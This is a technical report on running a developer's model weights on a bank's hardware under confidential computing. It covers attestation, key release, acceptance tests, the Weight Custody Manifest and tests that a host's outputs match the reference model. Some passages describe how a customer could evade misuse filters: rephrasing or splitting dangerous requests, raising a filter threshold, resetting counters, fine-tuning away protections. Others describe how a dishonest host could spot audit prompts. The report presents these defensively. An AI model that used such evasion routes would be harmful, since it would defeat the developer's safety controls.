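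| GPU confidential computing | Eight RTX PRO 6000, all in confidential mode, with single-GPU assignment | GPU firmware and mode | NVIDIA and the server maker or integrator |
| Host virtualisation | Ubuntu 24.04 or 25.10; QEMU 9.2.1 with SEV-SNP patches | Source of the QEMU build and hash of the virtual machine's boot firmware | Platform operator and provider of the virtual machine platform |
| Guest image | Minimal Ubuntu 24.04 with an inference server; no SSH or root shell | Hash of the image | Model provider and owner of the virtual machine platform |
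| NVIDIA software | Driver 580 or later, in the guest only | Driver version and GPU assignment | NVIDIA and platform operator |
| Key release | Fortanix software, in the versions its documentation gives | Nothing | Provider of the virtual machine platform and key-release authority |
| Network and storage | Encrypted web traffic to approved services only; no prompts or answers in the logs | Connection to the data needed for checking NVIDIA's evidence | Platform operator and security team |
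| Validation scope | Machine boots, attestation succeeds, broker releases a test key, model answers requests | Nothing | Server maker or integrator and solution architects |

Seven of the nine fields still contain items to be confirmed. For several items, NVIDIA gives the command that displays the value but not the value. Many of the missing values are firmware versions and hashes, which a verifier needs as reference values. The key-release field looks complete only because NVIDIA refers the reader to Fortanix for the versions. The sample is therefore a starting point for a validated configuration, and a developer that treated it as a finished approval would be approving a wide range of machines.

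Open-ended entries such as "Driver 580 or later" make the family even larger, because they include drivers that NVIDIA hasn't written yet. Before approving the host, the developer has to replace each such entry with the exact version tested.

Even the completed entries need checking. In the sample, NVIDIA labels AMD's EPYC 9555 server processor "Genoa", but it belongs to Turin, the generation after Genoa. The mistake may be harmless, but somebody looking up known flaws or reference values under "Genoa" would find those for the wrong processor.

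The GPU field also limits which models the host can run. The sample specifies single-GPU assignment, which apparently means one GPU for each protected virtual machine. Each RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory, so a model that doesn't fit would need several GPUs in the same virtual machine, a different configuration that needs its own tests. NVIDIA also excludes its two methods of dividing a GPU among several users.

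The guest image is the developer's main responsibility. Its hash must be in the reference-value service before the broker releases a real key. The ban on remote login is just as important. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* describes a sample virtual machine that allows root login over SSH with the default password 123456, which is convenient while engineers are setting up a server. If a developer approved such an image for a real model, anyone who knew the password could log in and read the weights, even with the TEE working as designed.

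The four tests in the last field have a serious gap because they check only that the host works when everything is in order. A key broker that gave the key to every machine that requested it would pass them all. The field's description also calls for negative tests, but NVIDIA's sample has none. NVIDIA does include them in its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. There the testers alter the guest image, turn off the GPU's confidential mode, let the supporting data expire and try to run commands inside the protected machine, and each attempt has to fail. Most of these tests would suit the example host equally well.

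None of the parties that supply evidence is an independent laboratory, and some of the evidence comes from the bank, which operates the platform. This can be acceptable for the host software, since the developer can have the important parts measured when it checks the individual machine. For the chips and firmware, the developer should ask for the outside reports described above, where they exist.

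### Why approval does not extend to other versions

NVIDIA warns that testing a configuration on one GPU generation, form factor, interconnect, driver or firmware version does not automatically cover another. One reason is that Blackwell introduced encryption of traffic between GPUs, so a test on Blackwell reveals little about whether someone could record that traffic on an earlier generation, and vice versa.

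Form factor matters because it changes what an attacker can reach. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, while the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit around the GPU on the circuit board, where the connections are easier to get at. A laboratory that had tested physical attacks on the H100 would have to assess the RTX PRO 6000 afresh. Similarly, NVIDIA's IGX programme for industrial computers requires each GPU configuration to be certified separately, even for performance.

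Firmware versions can differ in ways their numbers don't show. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns of a fault in Hopper firmware 1.6.0 that can make a GPU disappear from the server during start-up in Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all the GPUs to one virtual machine. The matrix recommends version 1.7.0 for that mode. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

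Hailu reports that Lenovo tested its Intel-based Hopper server with firmware 1.7.0 and its AMD-based one with 1.8.1, each with its own VBIOS and driver. A bank that installed 1.8.1 on the Intel server would have left the tested configuration with no supported way to return to 1.7.0. The developer would then have to approve the new combination or stop releasing keys to a machine that may be working properly. A site with several vendors' hardware has many more combinations to track.

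Published version numbers can also be wrong. In March 2026 Lenovo corrected the VBIOS version in its list of tested software for firmware 1.7.0. A developer that had copied the earlier number into its policy could have rejected hosts with the right firmware. NVIDIA treats its validation profile as a snapshot and sends readers to its current compatibility information, because support changes quickly.

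A developer may license its model only for a particular class of GPU, and NVIDIA wants the validation profile to record any such restriction. Under such a licence, a bank that replaced a broken RTX PRO 6000 with a different card could be outside both the tested configuration and the licence.

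## Checking an individual host before releasing the model key

Even if a server is of an approved type, someone may have modified it since it left the factory. The developer therefore checks the individual machine each time the model starts, and releases the decryption key only if the machine passes.

Suppose the developer has filled every gap in the example host's profile, and the bank wants to start the model. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for five components: a measured virtual machine image, a processor and GPU in their confidential modes, a verifier, a key service, and logs that don't expose what the machine has processed. Fortanix supplies the verifier and the key service for the example host, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. Fortanix offers them as a cloud service or as software for the customer's premises. Since the bank shouldn't run the key service for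 its own host, suppose the developer controls that service.

### The key-release exchange

The developer encrypts the weights, sends the bank the encrypted file and keeps the key. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* explains that the file can be included in the virtual machine's image, kept on encrypted storage or downloaded after the machine has started. The protected machine should compare the file's hash with the one the developer published, so that nobody can substitute an altered model.

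A program on the bank's premises has to decrypt the file before it can run the model. The rest of the exchange establishes which program that is and what it is running on.

The bank's host software now launches the protected virtual machine, known as the guest. Before the guest runs, AMD's SEV-SNP hashes the guest's starting memory, and the host can't change the result afterwards. The disk is too large to hash at launch, so a common solution is to put the disk's hash in the measured start-up settings and have the guest check each block when reading it.

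NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the launch settings that the parties have to agree on, from the virtual firmware to the number of virtual processors. AMD's launch policy, for example, can permit debugging, which lets the host read the guest's memory. The processor's signed report records this policy, so the verifier can refuse a guest that allows debugging. The number of virtual processors also affects the measurement, so a bank that added some to speed up the model would not get the key.

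Once the guest is running, it asks the key broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker accepts only once. The guest must include this number in its evidence. Without the challenge, the bank could run the approved software once, save the signed evidence, then load altered software and submit the saved copy. The broker rejects this replay attack because the saved evidence contains an old challenge.

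The guest also generates a temporary pair of transport keys and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then requests a signed report from the processor. Help Net Security describes OPAQUE's version of the exchange, in which the evidence links the challenge, the measurement of the running workload and the public transport key.

The guest also collects signed evidence from the GPU about its firmware and mode. If the bank has left the GPU's confidential mode off, the host may be able to read the weights on the GPU, even though the processor is working correctly. The GPU's evidence shows that the mode is off, so the broker refuses to release the key. The verifier relies on the guest to query the GPU it will use, which is reasonable only because the measurement covers the guest's software.

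With one GPU per protected machine, a bank using all eight GPUs would run eight copies of the model and go through the exchange once for each copy.

The verifier next checks who signed the evidence. It follows one chain of certificates from the processor's key to AMD and another from the GPU's key to NVIDIA, and checks whether any certificate has been revoked. This stops a bank from passing with a program that prints the expected hashes, because the program has no key that AMD or NVIDIA has certified. It doesn't stop an attacker who has extracted a genuine key from a chip. Help Net Security notes that the attacker's signatures would be just as valid, and that OPAQUE refers readers to research on such attacks but doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

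The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only the particular chips in the bank's servers, since an AMD report can include an identifier for the individual processor. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless. The bank could still extract the key from its own processor if it had the skill and equipment.

Once the signatures are confirmed, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values. The hardware suppliers provide the values for the firmware, and the developer provides those for the guest. An altered guest has a different hash, so it fails this check. The verifier can also reject firmware from before a security fix, which stops the bank from returning to a version with a known flaw. Collecting reference values from several suppliers is easier if they use the same format. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, proposes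 a common format and describes how a verifier should compare the values with the evidence.

If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key so that only the guest's private transport key can decrypt it. This step stops a relay attack. Suppose the bank has two servers, one running the approved software and one running a version that copies the weights. The altered server requests a challenge, passes it to the approved server, and submits the resulting evidence as its own. The evidence is fresh and accurate, so the broker can't detect the relay from the challenge or the measurements. But the broker encrypts the model key to the approved server's transport key, so the altered server can't decrypt it. The bank could try to make the approved server attest to the altered server's transport key, but the approved software attests only to keys it has generated itself, and changing that behaviour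 would change the measurement, which would then no longer match.

The guest can now open the model key, decrypt the weights inside protected memory and start answering requests. The mathematics in attestation supports only the signatures and hashes, so NVIDIA's claim that the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure" is too strong.

### Servers that run several containers

A launch measurement can miss the program that handles the weights. On the example host, the inference server is part of the guest image, so the launch measurement covers it. Many companies instead use Kubernetes to start programs in containers, which are separate packages that share an operating system.

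Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a problem in the company's own product, which protects a whole Kubernetes server as one virtual machine. Containers start after the virtual machine launches, so two containers running different programs have the same attestation. A broker that relied only on the launch measurement would release the model key to either one. The broker also cannot rely on Kubernetes to identify the containers, because the untrusted operator controls the software that assigns their identities.

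Confidential AI had to create an identity for each workload and bind it to the attestation. In its design, a container gets no key if it runs an unapproved image, or the approved image with different start-up arguments, which can change what a program does without changing its code. A developer whose customer uses Kubernetes should therefore ask which software the attestation includes, since attestation of the server may not cover the inference program.

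### The Weight Custody Manifest

The developer also has to tell the broker which hosts are acceptable. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a common format for these instructions. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published in September 2026. The specification is open but has not reached version 1.0, so details may change.

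A manifest specifies a particular set of weights, the serving-image measurements that may unlock them, and the evidence the platform must supply, including evidence from a GPU if the policy requires it. A reviewer can therefore see in one file which model and software the parties have approved.

The model developer (the builder) and the operator of the key-release service (the custodian) both sign the manifest. If the custodian is a separate company, neither party can change the policy without invalidating the other's signature. If the same company fills both roles, the second signature adds little.

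WCM can also link to OpenSSF Model Signing, a method for publishers to sign model files. The signature helps a customer confirm where the file came from. The manifest is still needed to determine whether a given server may decrypt it.

The broker has to pin the manifest, which means storing the identity of the approved version in advance and refusing any other. According to Siddique, valid signatures don't give authority to a policy supplied by the caller. The bank could, for example, create two keys, label one "builder" and the other "custodian", and use them to put valid signatures on a manifest that approves its altered software.

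Pinning also protects against old manifests. Suppose the developer approved a serving image in October and found a serious bug in it in November. The October manifest still has valid signatures from both parties, and the bank may have kept a copy, but a broker that has pinned only the November manifest will reject it. Pinning adds some work, because each new serving image needs a new manifest, two new signatures and a change at the broker. Anyone who can change the pin can also admit an unsafe image, so the developer should protect that permission as carefully as the model key.

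### A demonstration with one changed measurement

Siddique's article includes a small public example program that illustrates the broker's decision. The program creates a manifest, signs it with builder and custodian keys, checks both signatures and pins the manifest at the broker. It then requests the key twice, each time with a fresh challenge.

The first request contained the approved measurement, and the broker released the key. The second contained a measurement representing a modified serving program. The broker refused it, reporting that the measurement was not in the manifest's accepted set. The manifest did not change between requests.

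The example uses only synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and it neither loads a model nor uses a hardware enclave. According to Help Net Security, the broker and the workload run in a single ordinary Python process. The example therefore shows that the broker's code compares a measurement with a list and acts on the result. A developer would also want to know whether a real processor reports a different measurement when somebody modifies the serving program, and whether the sealed key is unreadable to everyone except its intended recipient, but the example tests neither.

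OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from the company that designed the standard. The tests also didn't cover the example host, which combines AMD processors with a newer generation of GPU. The developer would have to repeat the test on the bank's server, starting with a harmless test key.

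### NVIDIA's requirements and acceptance tests

NVIDIA's requirements for the exchange don't depend on any one product. Under *Required Capabilities*, an implementation must:

- start the workload inside a measured virtual machine;
- produce fresh evidence about the processor, GPU, guest image, launch configuration and firmware;
- release the model key only if the evidence matches the policy and contains the verifier's fresh challenge;
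- keep the key out of storage that the host can see and out of the usual tools for managing virtual machines;
- keep the model encrypted whenever it is outside the protected machine;
- refuse to proceed if the evidence, reference values, policy or supporting data don't match;
- log attestation and key release without recording prompts, answers, weights, keys or customer data.

NVIDIA accepts any combination of products that does the equivalent. It doesn't name anyone to judge this, so in practice the developer has to decide.

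The sample profile for the example host tests only whether everything works under normal conditions. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* is more demanding, since most of its nine tests check that the system refuses something. "Collateral" in the table means the supporting data a verifier needs, such as certificates and revocation lists.

| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
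|---|---|---|
| Approved virtual machine requests a sample key | It receives the harmless test key only after attestation succeeds, and runs normally | Guest logs, verifier's decision, key-release record, service health |
| Guest image or launch measurement is not approved | No key | Refusal identifying the image, measurement or reference value |
| Someone alters the virtual firmware, virtual processors, kernel, disk image or launch policy | No key | Refusal identifying the changed measurement or build |
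| GPU is not in the required confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails | GPU or host status, or reason for the refusal |
| Collateral is missing or out of date | Attestation fails before key release | Verifier's error and the collateral concerned |
| Key service is down or its policy refuses the request | Workload stops with an error the operator can act on | Type of error, key and request identifiers, policy version |
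| Model developer disables the application's or model's key | Decryption fails at start-up, and the service doesn't run on old access | Refusal, application and key identifiers, policy version, start-up error |
| Someone tries remote login, debugging, the console, attaching from the host or a memory dump | The attempt fails, or follows an emergency procedure that exposes neither model nor key | Record of the refusal, and a forensic record without model data or sensitive content |
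| Developer replaces the model file or key | The new one works, and the old key is unavailable as the policy requires | New measurements and hashes, with an audit record |

A host could pass all nine tests and still be open to replay and relay attacks, because none of the tests reuses old evidence or forwards a challenge to another machine. The developer can test for replay by submitting yesterday's evidence with today's request, and for relay by having an unapproved machine pass its challenge to an approved one. It could also test a revoked certificate, which is a different fault from missing or expired collateral.

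The test of remote login and debugging also has an exception for emergencies. An engineer may need it when a hospital's model stops working at night, but the phrase "emergency procedure" could cover many other situations. The developer should know who can start the procedure and should confirm that the machine erases the model key and weights before anyone logs in.

The bank controls the host and could edit its logs. The developer's broker keeps a more reliable record of which requests it refused and why, but that record doesn't show what happened inside the host.

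Refusing the key whenever something is wrong can prevent an honest bank from running the model. If the server restarts while the broker is unreachable, the model stays off until the connection returns. An expired certificate can have the same effect. NVIDIA therefore wants error messages to identify the cause, such as a missing launch setting or an unavailable key service. Without such messages, the bank's engineers may spend hours looking for an attack when the cause is an expired certificate.

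### Reviewing the serving image

A matching measurement doesn't show that software is safe, so the developer has to review the serving image before approving it. Siddique warns that attestation doesn't remove an approved export function from an application. If the developer approves a serving program that includes a command to write the model to disk, every check in the exchange will work correctly, and the broker will still give the key to a program that can give the bank a readable copy.

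Such commands can have innocent origins. Engineers may want to save a converted model so that it loads faster, or to record the contents of memory after a crash. The reviewer has to look for every route by which weights or keys could leave protected memory:

- functions that save or convert the model;
- crash reports, debugging output and temporary files;
- network connections to destinations that the developer has not approved;
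- plug-ins and settings that the bank can supply after launch.

A program may write nothing to disk by default but have a setting that turns on detailed logging, which is easy to overlook. If the bank can change that setting without changing the measurement, reviewing the default behaviour isn't enough. The developer can include the settings in the measurement or remove the logging option.

NVIDIA advises building the image through a controlled process, leaving out unnecessary packages and disabling interactive administration. Any temporary readable copy of the model must stay inside the guest, which deletes it at shutdown.

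The bank also has reasons to want a review. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for the Kubernetes version of the architecture, does not cover malicious images supplied by the model provider or applications that log customers' data. A TEE would hide either problem from the bank's administrators because they can't inspect the program running inside it. The bank can limit the damage by controlling the guest's network connections.

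NVIDIA thinks the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code. Instead, they agree on signed files, measured builds, network paths, logging rules and the key-release policy. For high-assurance uses, NVIDIA suggests adding source review, an outside audit, a list of the software's components or evidence of a reproducible build.

A reproducible build lets an auditor check that the approved image matches the source code they reviewed. Two people who compile the same source normally get slightly different files, with different hashes. If the build is reproducible, they get identical files, so the auditor can build the image from the source and confirm that its measurement matches the approved one. Without this check, the developer may have approved a different program from the one the auditor reviewed.

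If the review misses a bug, later attestation won't reveal that someone has exploited it. For example, if a malicious prompt takes over the serving program an hour after launch, a new report will still contain the same launch measurement.

### Filters inside the measured image

The developer can use the same exchange to keep its misuse filters in place. It builds an input filter, the model server and an output filter into one guest image. The input filter examines each request before it reaches the model, and the output filter examines each answer before it leaves. The developer approves the measurement of the whole image. If the bank removes a filter or edits its code, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the key.

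The design has to prevent the bank from bypassing the filters. The bank must not be able to reach the model server directly, so the guest should accept requests only through the input filter. The measurement has to cover the filter's settings as well as its code. If the filter read its blocking threshold from a file on the bank's disk, the bank could raise the threshold until the filter blocked nothing. Many filters are themselves small AI models, and their weights need the same protection.

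The server should also refuse to load extra weights from the customer. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in protections without reducing its task performance (described in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). A bank may well want to fine-tune the model on its own documents, so the developer must either forbid this or test each modified version before approving it.

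NVIDIA's architecture doesn't supply any of this. It lists the inference server, start-up logic and certificate handling among the image's contents, but no misuse filters, and none of the nine acceptance tests checks for them. The developer should add three tests that send a request the filter should block, try to reach the model directly, and try to start an image without the filter.

Passing these tests would show that the filter runs and that the bank can't easily bypass it, but not that the filter recognises every dangerous request. Someone at the bank can rephrase a request until it gets through, or split a dangerous task into questions that look harmless. API users can try this too, but the developer may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. On the bank's host, the developer doesn't see the prompts, so the user can keep trying.

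The filter could count suspicious requests and stop serving after a certain number, but the bank could erase a count in memory by restarting the machine, and may be able to replace a count on disk with an older copy. The developer's broker could keep the count instead. The guest would then have to stop serving when it can't reach the broker, because the bank also controls the network and could block the reports. The guest could send these reports when the host renews its authorisation, which WCM requires it to do regularly.

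Filters on the bank's host also take longer to update. When users find a new way past a filter on an API, the developer can change the filter the same day. To change one on the bank's host, the developer has to build and review a new image, register its measurement and withdraw approval of the old image. A copy that is already running keeps the old filter until it restarts or its authorisation runs out.

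## Testing interoperability and model output

A host can pass every attestation check and still be a poor place to run a model, because attestation only identifies the hardware and software. Three possible problems each need their own test. The host's key-release software may read a manifest differently than another company's software does, the model's answers may be worse than those from the developer's own servers, or the host's protected mode may be so slow that the bank has to buy many more GPUs.

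### What the Weight Custody Manifest suite tests

Suppose two companies each write a key broker for the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), OPAQUE's format for key-release conditions. If a manifest doesn't mention GPU evidence, one broker might release the key without any, while the other treats the omission as an error and withholds the key. An attacker would look for the more lenient broker. A conformance test can expose such differences by giving every implementation the same inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

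OPAQUE's suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, according to Help Net Security. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, lists four subjects: manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody of the key while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. If the two lists are in the same order, the largest level covers key release.

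Siddique ran the suite on version 0.28.2 of OPAQUE's own software, which passed all 91 cases. He calls this a self-test and "not independent certification". OPAQUE wrote the specification, the software and the cases, so a mistake in the company's reasoning could be in all three. A pass by another company's broker would be more informative because it would show that a second team had reached the same decisions in those 91 cases. It would still prove nothing about real chips, since the suite uses synthetic certificates and no GPU cryptography.

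OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. A build is a packaged copy of existing code, so two builds of the same source code should agree, and they share its bugs. The result suggests that the build process is repeatable, which helps an auditor. It does not suggest that two teams working from the specification would write compatible programs. Siddique himself writes that an open format needs independent implementations.

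The suite has the same gaps as OPAQUE's example program, so a separate test on the bank's server has to use real attestation evidence, a serving image that has actually been modified, and a sealed key that a second machine tries to open. The test should also check the server's memory after the host's authorisation lapses. WCM requires the host to stop serving and wipe its key at that point, but Siddique warns that a Python program can record this change without erasing a production machine's memory.

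### Why the same weights give different answers

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and the server uses the scores to choose one. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change the choice, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

Rounding is one source of such differences. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result, and that order depends on the chip, the kernel (the low-level program that performs an operation) and how many requests the server is processing together.

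*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through the same software 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the server always picked the highest-scoring token. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted kernels that remove this variation. These kernels give identical results only when the model, software and device stay the same, so they wouldn't make the output of the bank's RTX PRO 6000 match that of a different chip in the developer's data centre.

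Lower numerical precision has a larger effect. An operator can quantize the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, to fit it into about a quarter of the memory. The answers often look normal, so the change is hard to notice in ordinary use.

The software around the model can degrade its output the most, as an engineer found when running Kimi K2, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on the inference software vLLM. The test involved tool calls, which are structured requests to another program, for example to look up an account balance. On Moonshot's own service, 4,000 test requests produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no format errors, while on vLLM they produced only 218 valid tool calls.

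vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the gap to three faults. Two were in the use of the chat template, the rules that turn a conversation into the exact text format the model learned in training. vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often just continued the conversation in plain text. It also converted empty messages into lists, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. The third fault was in the parser that extracts tool calls from the model's text. It threw away calls whose identifiers deviated slightly from the official format.

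After the fixes, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 1,007 and 971). The model now attempted about as many calls as on Moonshot's service, but roughly a quarter failed the format check, sometimes because the model called a tool that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service includes a component that prevents such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. Part of the quality that users associated with Kimi K2 therefore came from Moonshot's serving software rather than the model's weights.

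According to the post, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests finished both before and after the fixes, so a bank that monitored only failed requests would have noticed no difference.

On the example host, the developer supplies the guest image, which should rule out most template and parser mistakes. Those mistakes become likely again if the bank or a server vendor builds the image. Numerical differences remain in either case because they depend partly on the hardware.

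### The tests that Moonshot and OpenAI publish

In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot explained that it had responded to such problems with a public test that lets customers compare hosts on more than price and speed. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those of Moonshot's service. Karvonen and colleagues note that some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity. Moonshot's own standard and "turbo" services differed by 15 valid calls, so a perfect match isn't a realistic target.

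*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the broader verifier that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot found that many poor benchmark results came from hosts using the wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. A host therefore has to pass a check of these settings before the other tests begin.

| Check | Faults it is meant to expose | Reference result from Moonshot's service |
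|---|---|---|
| API settings | Sampling settings that the host ignores or changes | All tests must pass |
| OCRBench | Broken image handling, in a five-minute test | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Memory and quantization faults that show up in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Comparison with the official API's calls |
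| SWE-Bench | Faults in long coding tasks | Test not released |

The full evaluation took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A bank could run it before going live and after a major update, but it takes too long to run at every restart. Moonshot's announcement doesn't include a pass mark for the benchmark scores, so a developer using a similar test would have to decide how far below 98.4 a score could fall and still pass.

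OpenAI sets a test for hosts that run gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains that these models need a particular conversation format and can call tools in the middle of their reasoning. The host has to pass the earlier reasoning back to the model along with the tool's result, and may get worse answers if it leaves that reasoning out.

OpenAI's compatibility test sends requests that should lead to tool calls. A correct host should show no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k and pass^k. In the usual definitions, pass@k is the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that succeed in all k. Pass^k is stricter, but a host with occasional faults can still meet the threshold. If k is 5 and every call has a 2% chance of failing, the expected pass^k is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the host would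 probably pass about half the time or more.

OpenAI calls this a smoke test and says it doesn't guarantee accurate inference. For more assurance it recommends benchmarks in mathematics, science and health, with 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, and expects results "similar" to its own, though it doesn't define "similar". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had pointed out that a conformance suite would be easy to build if models were deterministic. Since they aren't, a test of a model's output has to allow some variation, and somebody has to choose how much.

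### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

A developer that controls all the software can still serve its own model badly. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on each. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex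 AI.

The other two faults affected TPUs. A faulty configuration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer.

The third fault involved Anthropic's TPU software, which ran some steps in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit. The steps could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens. The search returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the search with an exact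 one.

Anthropic's usual evaluations missed these faults. The company blames noisy tests and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. On the bank's host, the developer would see no conversations, so it would depend even more on good tests and on complaints from the bank.

Neither TPU fault reached the third-party platforms. A model that works well on one kind of hardware may therefore be faulty on another, even when the same company maintains both versions. A developer that approves several types of host should run the output tests on each type.

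### How many requests a comparison needs

Rare faults need large tests. Suppose that 1% of tool calls fail on the developer's reference server, and that it wants to detect a host where 3% fail. It accepts a 5% chance of flagging a host that is really no different (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching the bad one (the power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of requests for each host:

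n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The values 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. With 765 requests each, the developer should expect about 8 failures on the reference server and 23 on the bad host. With only 100 each, it would expect one and three, and would catch the bad host less than one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be only weak evidence that the host matches the reference.

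The requests should cover different tasks, because sending one prompt 765 times mostly tests that prompt. If the developer has already measured the reference rate very precisely, fewer than 400 requests on the bank's host would be enough. Smaller differences take many more requests to detect, about 7,750 per host to tell 1% from 1.5%. A developer that tests many hosts should expect about one false alarm for every 20 good hosts at this significance level, and should repeat a failed test before rejecting the host.

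### Comparing a host with a trusted copy

Counting failures wastes information, because each answer contains hundreds of tokens that the developer could check separately. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method that checks them individually.

When a server chooses a token at random, it normally uses a pseudo-random generator that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same "random" values. In the common sampling method that Token-DiFR uses, the server adds such a value g, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score ℓ:

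z = ℓ + T × g

The host then picks the token with the highest z. The verifier knows the seed, so it can run the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, add the same values and see which token has the highest z at each position. If the host picked another token, the verifier calculates the gap between the two tokens' z values. Rounding usually causes small gaps. Frequent or large gaps suggest a different model, different settings or a bug.

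The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 98% of the tokens matched between honest hosts and the verifier. The method distinguished a host using 4-bit weights from an honest one almost perfectly within 300 tokens, the length of one long answer. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

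The method was less sensitive when the researchers mixed GPU types. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they counted both NVIDIA's older A100 and its H200 as honest hosts. The extra variation hid a small change in temperature and a rare sampling bug, although a different way of combining the gaps recovered most of the lost sensitivity. When host and verifier had the same GPU type and software, the method detected every fault. The developer should therefore keep a trusted machine of the same type as the bank's, or at least calibrate the test on one.

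Someone also has to decide what counts as an honest host. The researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on a second serving program, from Hugging Face, and found differences as large as those from the 8-bit memory. They left this program out of their main comparison but say the user should decide whether a host running it counts as honest.

Other methods need less cooperation from the host. Model equality testing, for example, needs no seed and compares a sample of the host's answers with a sample from the reference weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten answers per prompt, so in a typical case it would miss a real difference almost a quarter of the time.

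A dishonest host might also recognise the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a provider that identifies published audit prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. The bank can't do this on the example host, because the key unlocks only the approved weights inside the approved image. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model could do it, so its customers should include unpublished prompts in their tests.

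The bank may want proof too, because it pays for a particular model. Without the weights, it can't run Token-DiFR. It can compare today's answers with earlier ones, which would reveal a change but not which model it had at the start. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the weights, that the host did the calculation correctly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate from the paper on TOPLOC, another verification method, that one such system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary processor, for closed models running in their normal number format. To allow for rounding, the proof would tolerate a small, publicly stated share of deviations.

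### What protected mode costs

NVIDIA claims "up to 98%" of normal performance with confidential computing on, which is close to the best result in its own measurements. The company ran Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on an HGX B300 server with confidential computing on and off. With inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens each, confidential computing reduced throughput (tokens per second) by 2.0% with 4 simultaneous requests and by 7.5% with 128. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, the loss was between 1.0% and 3.6%.

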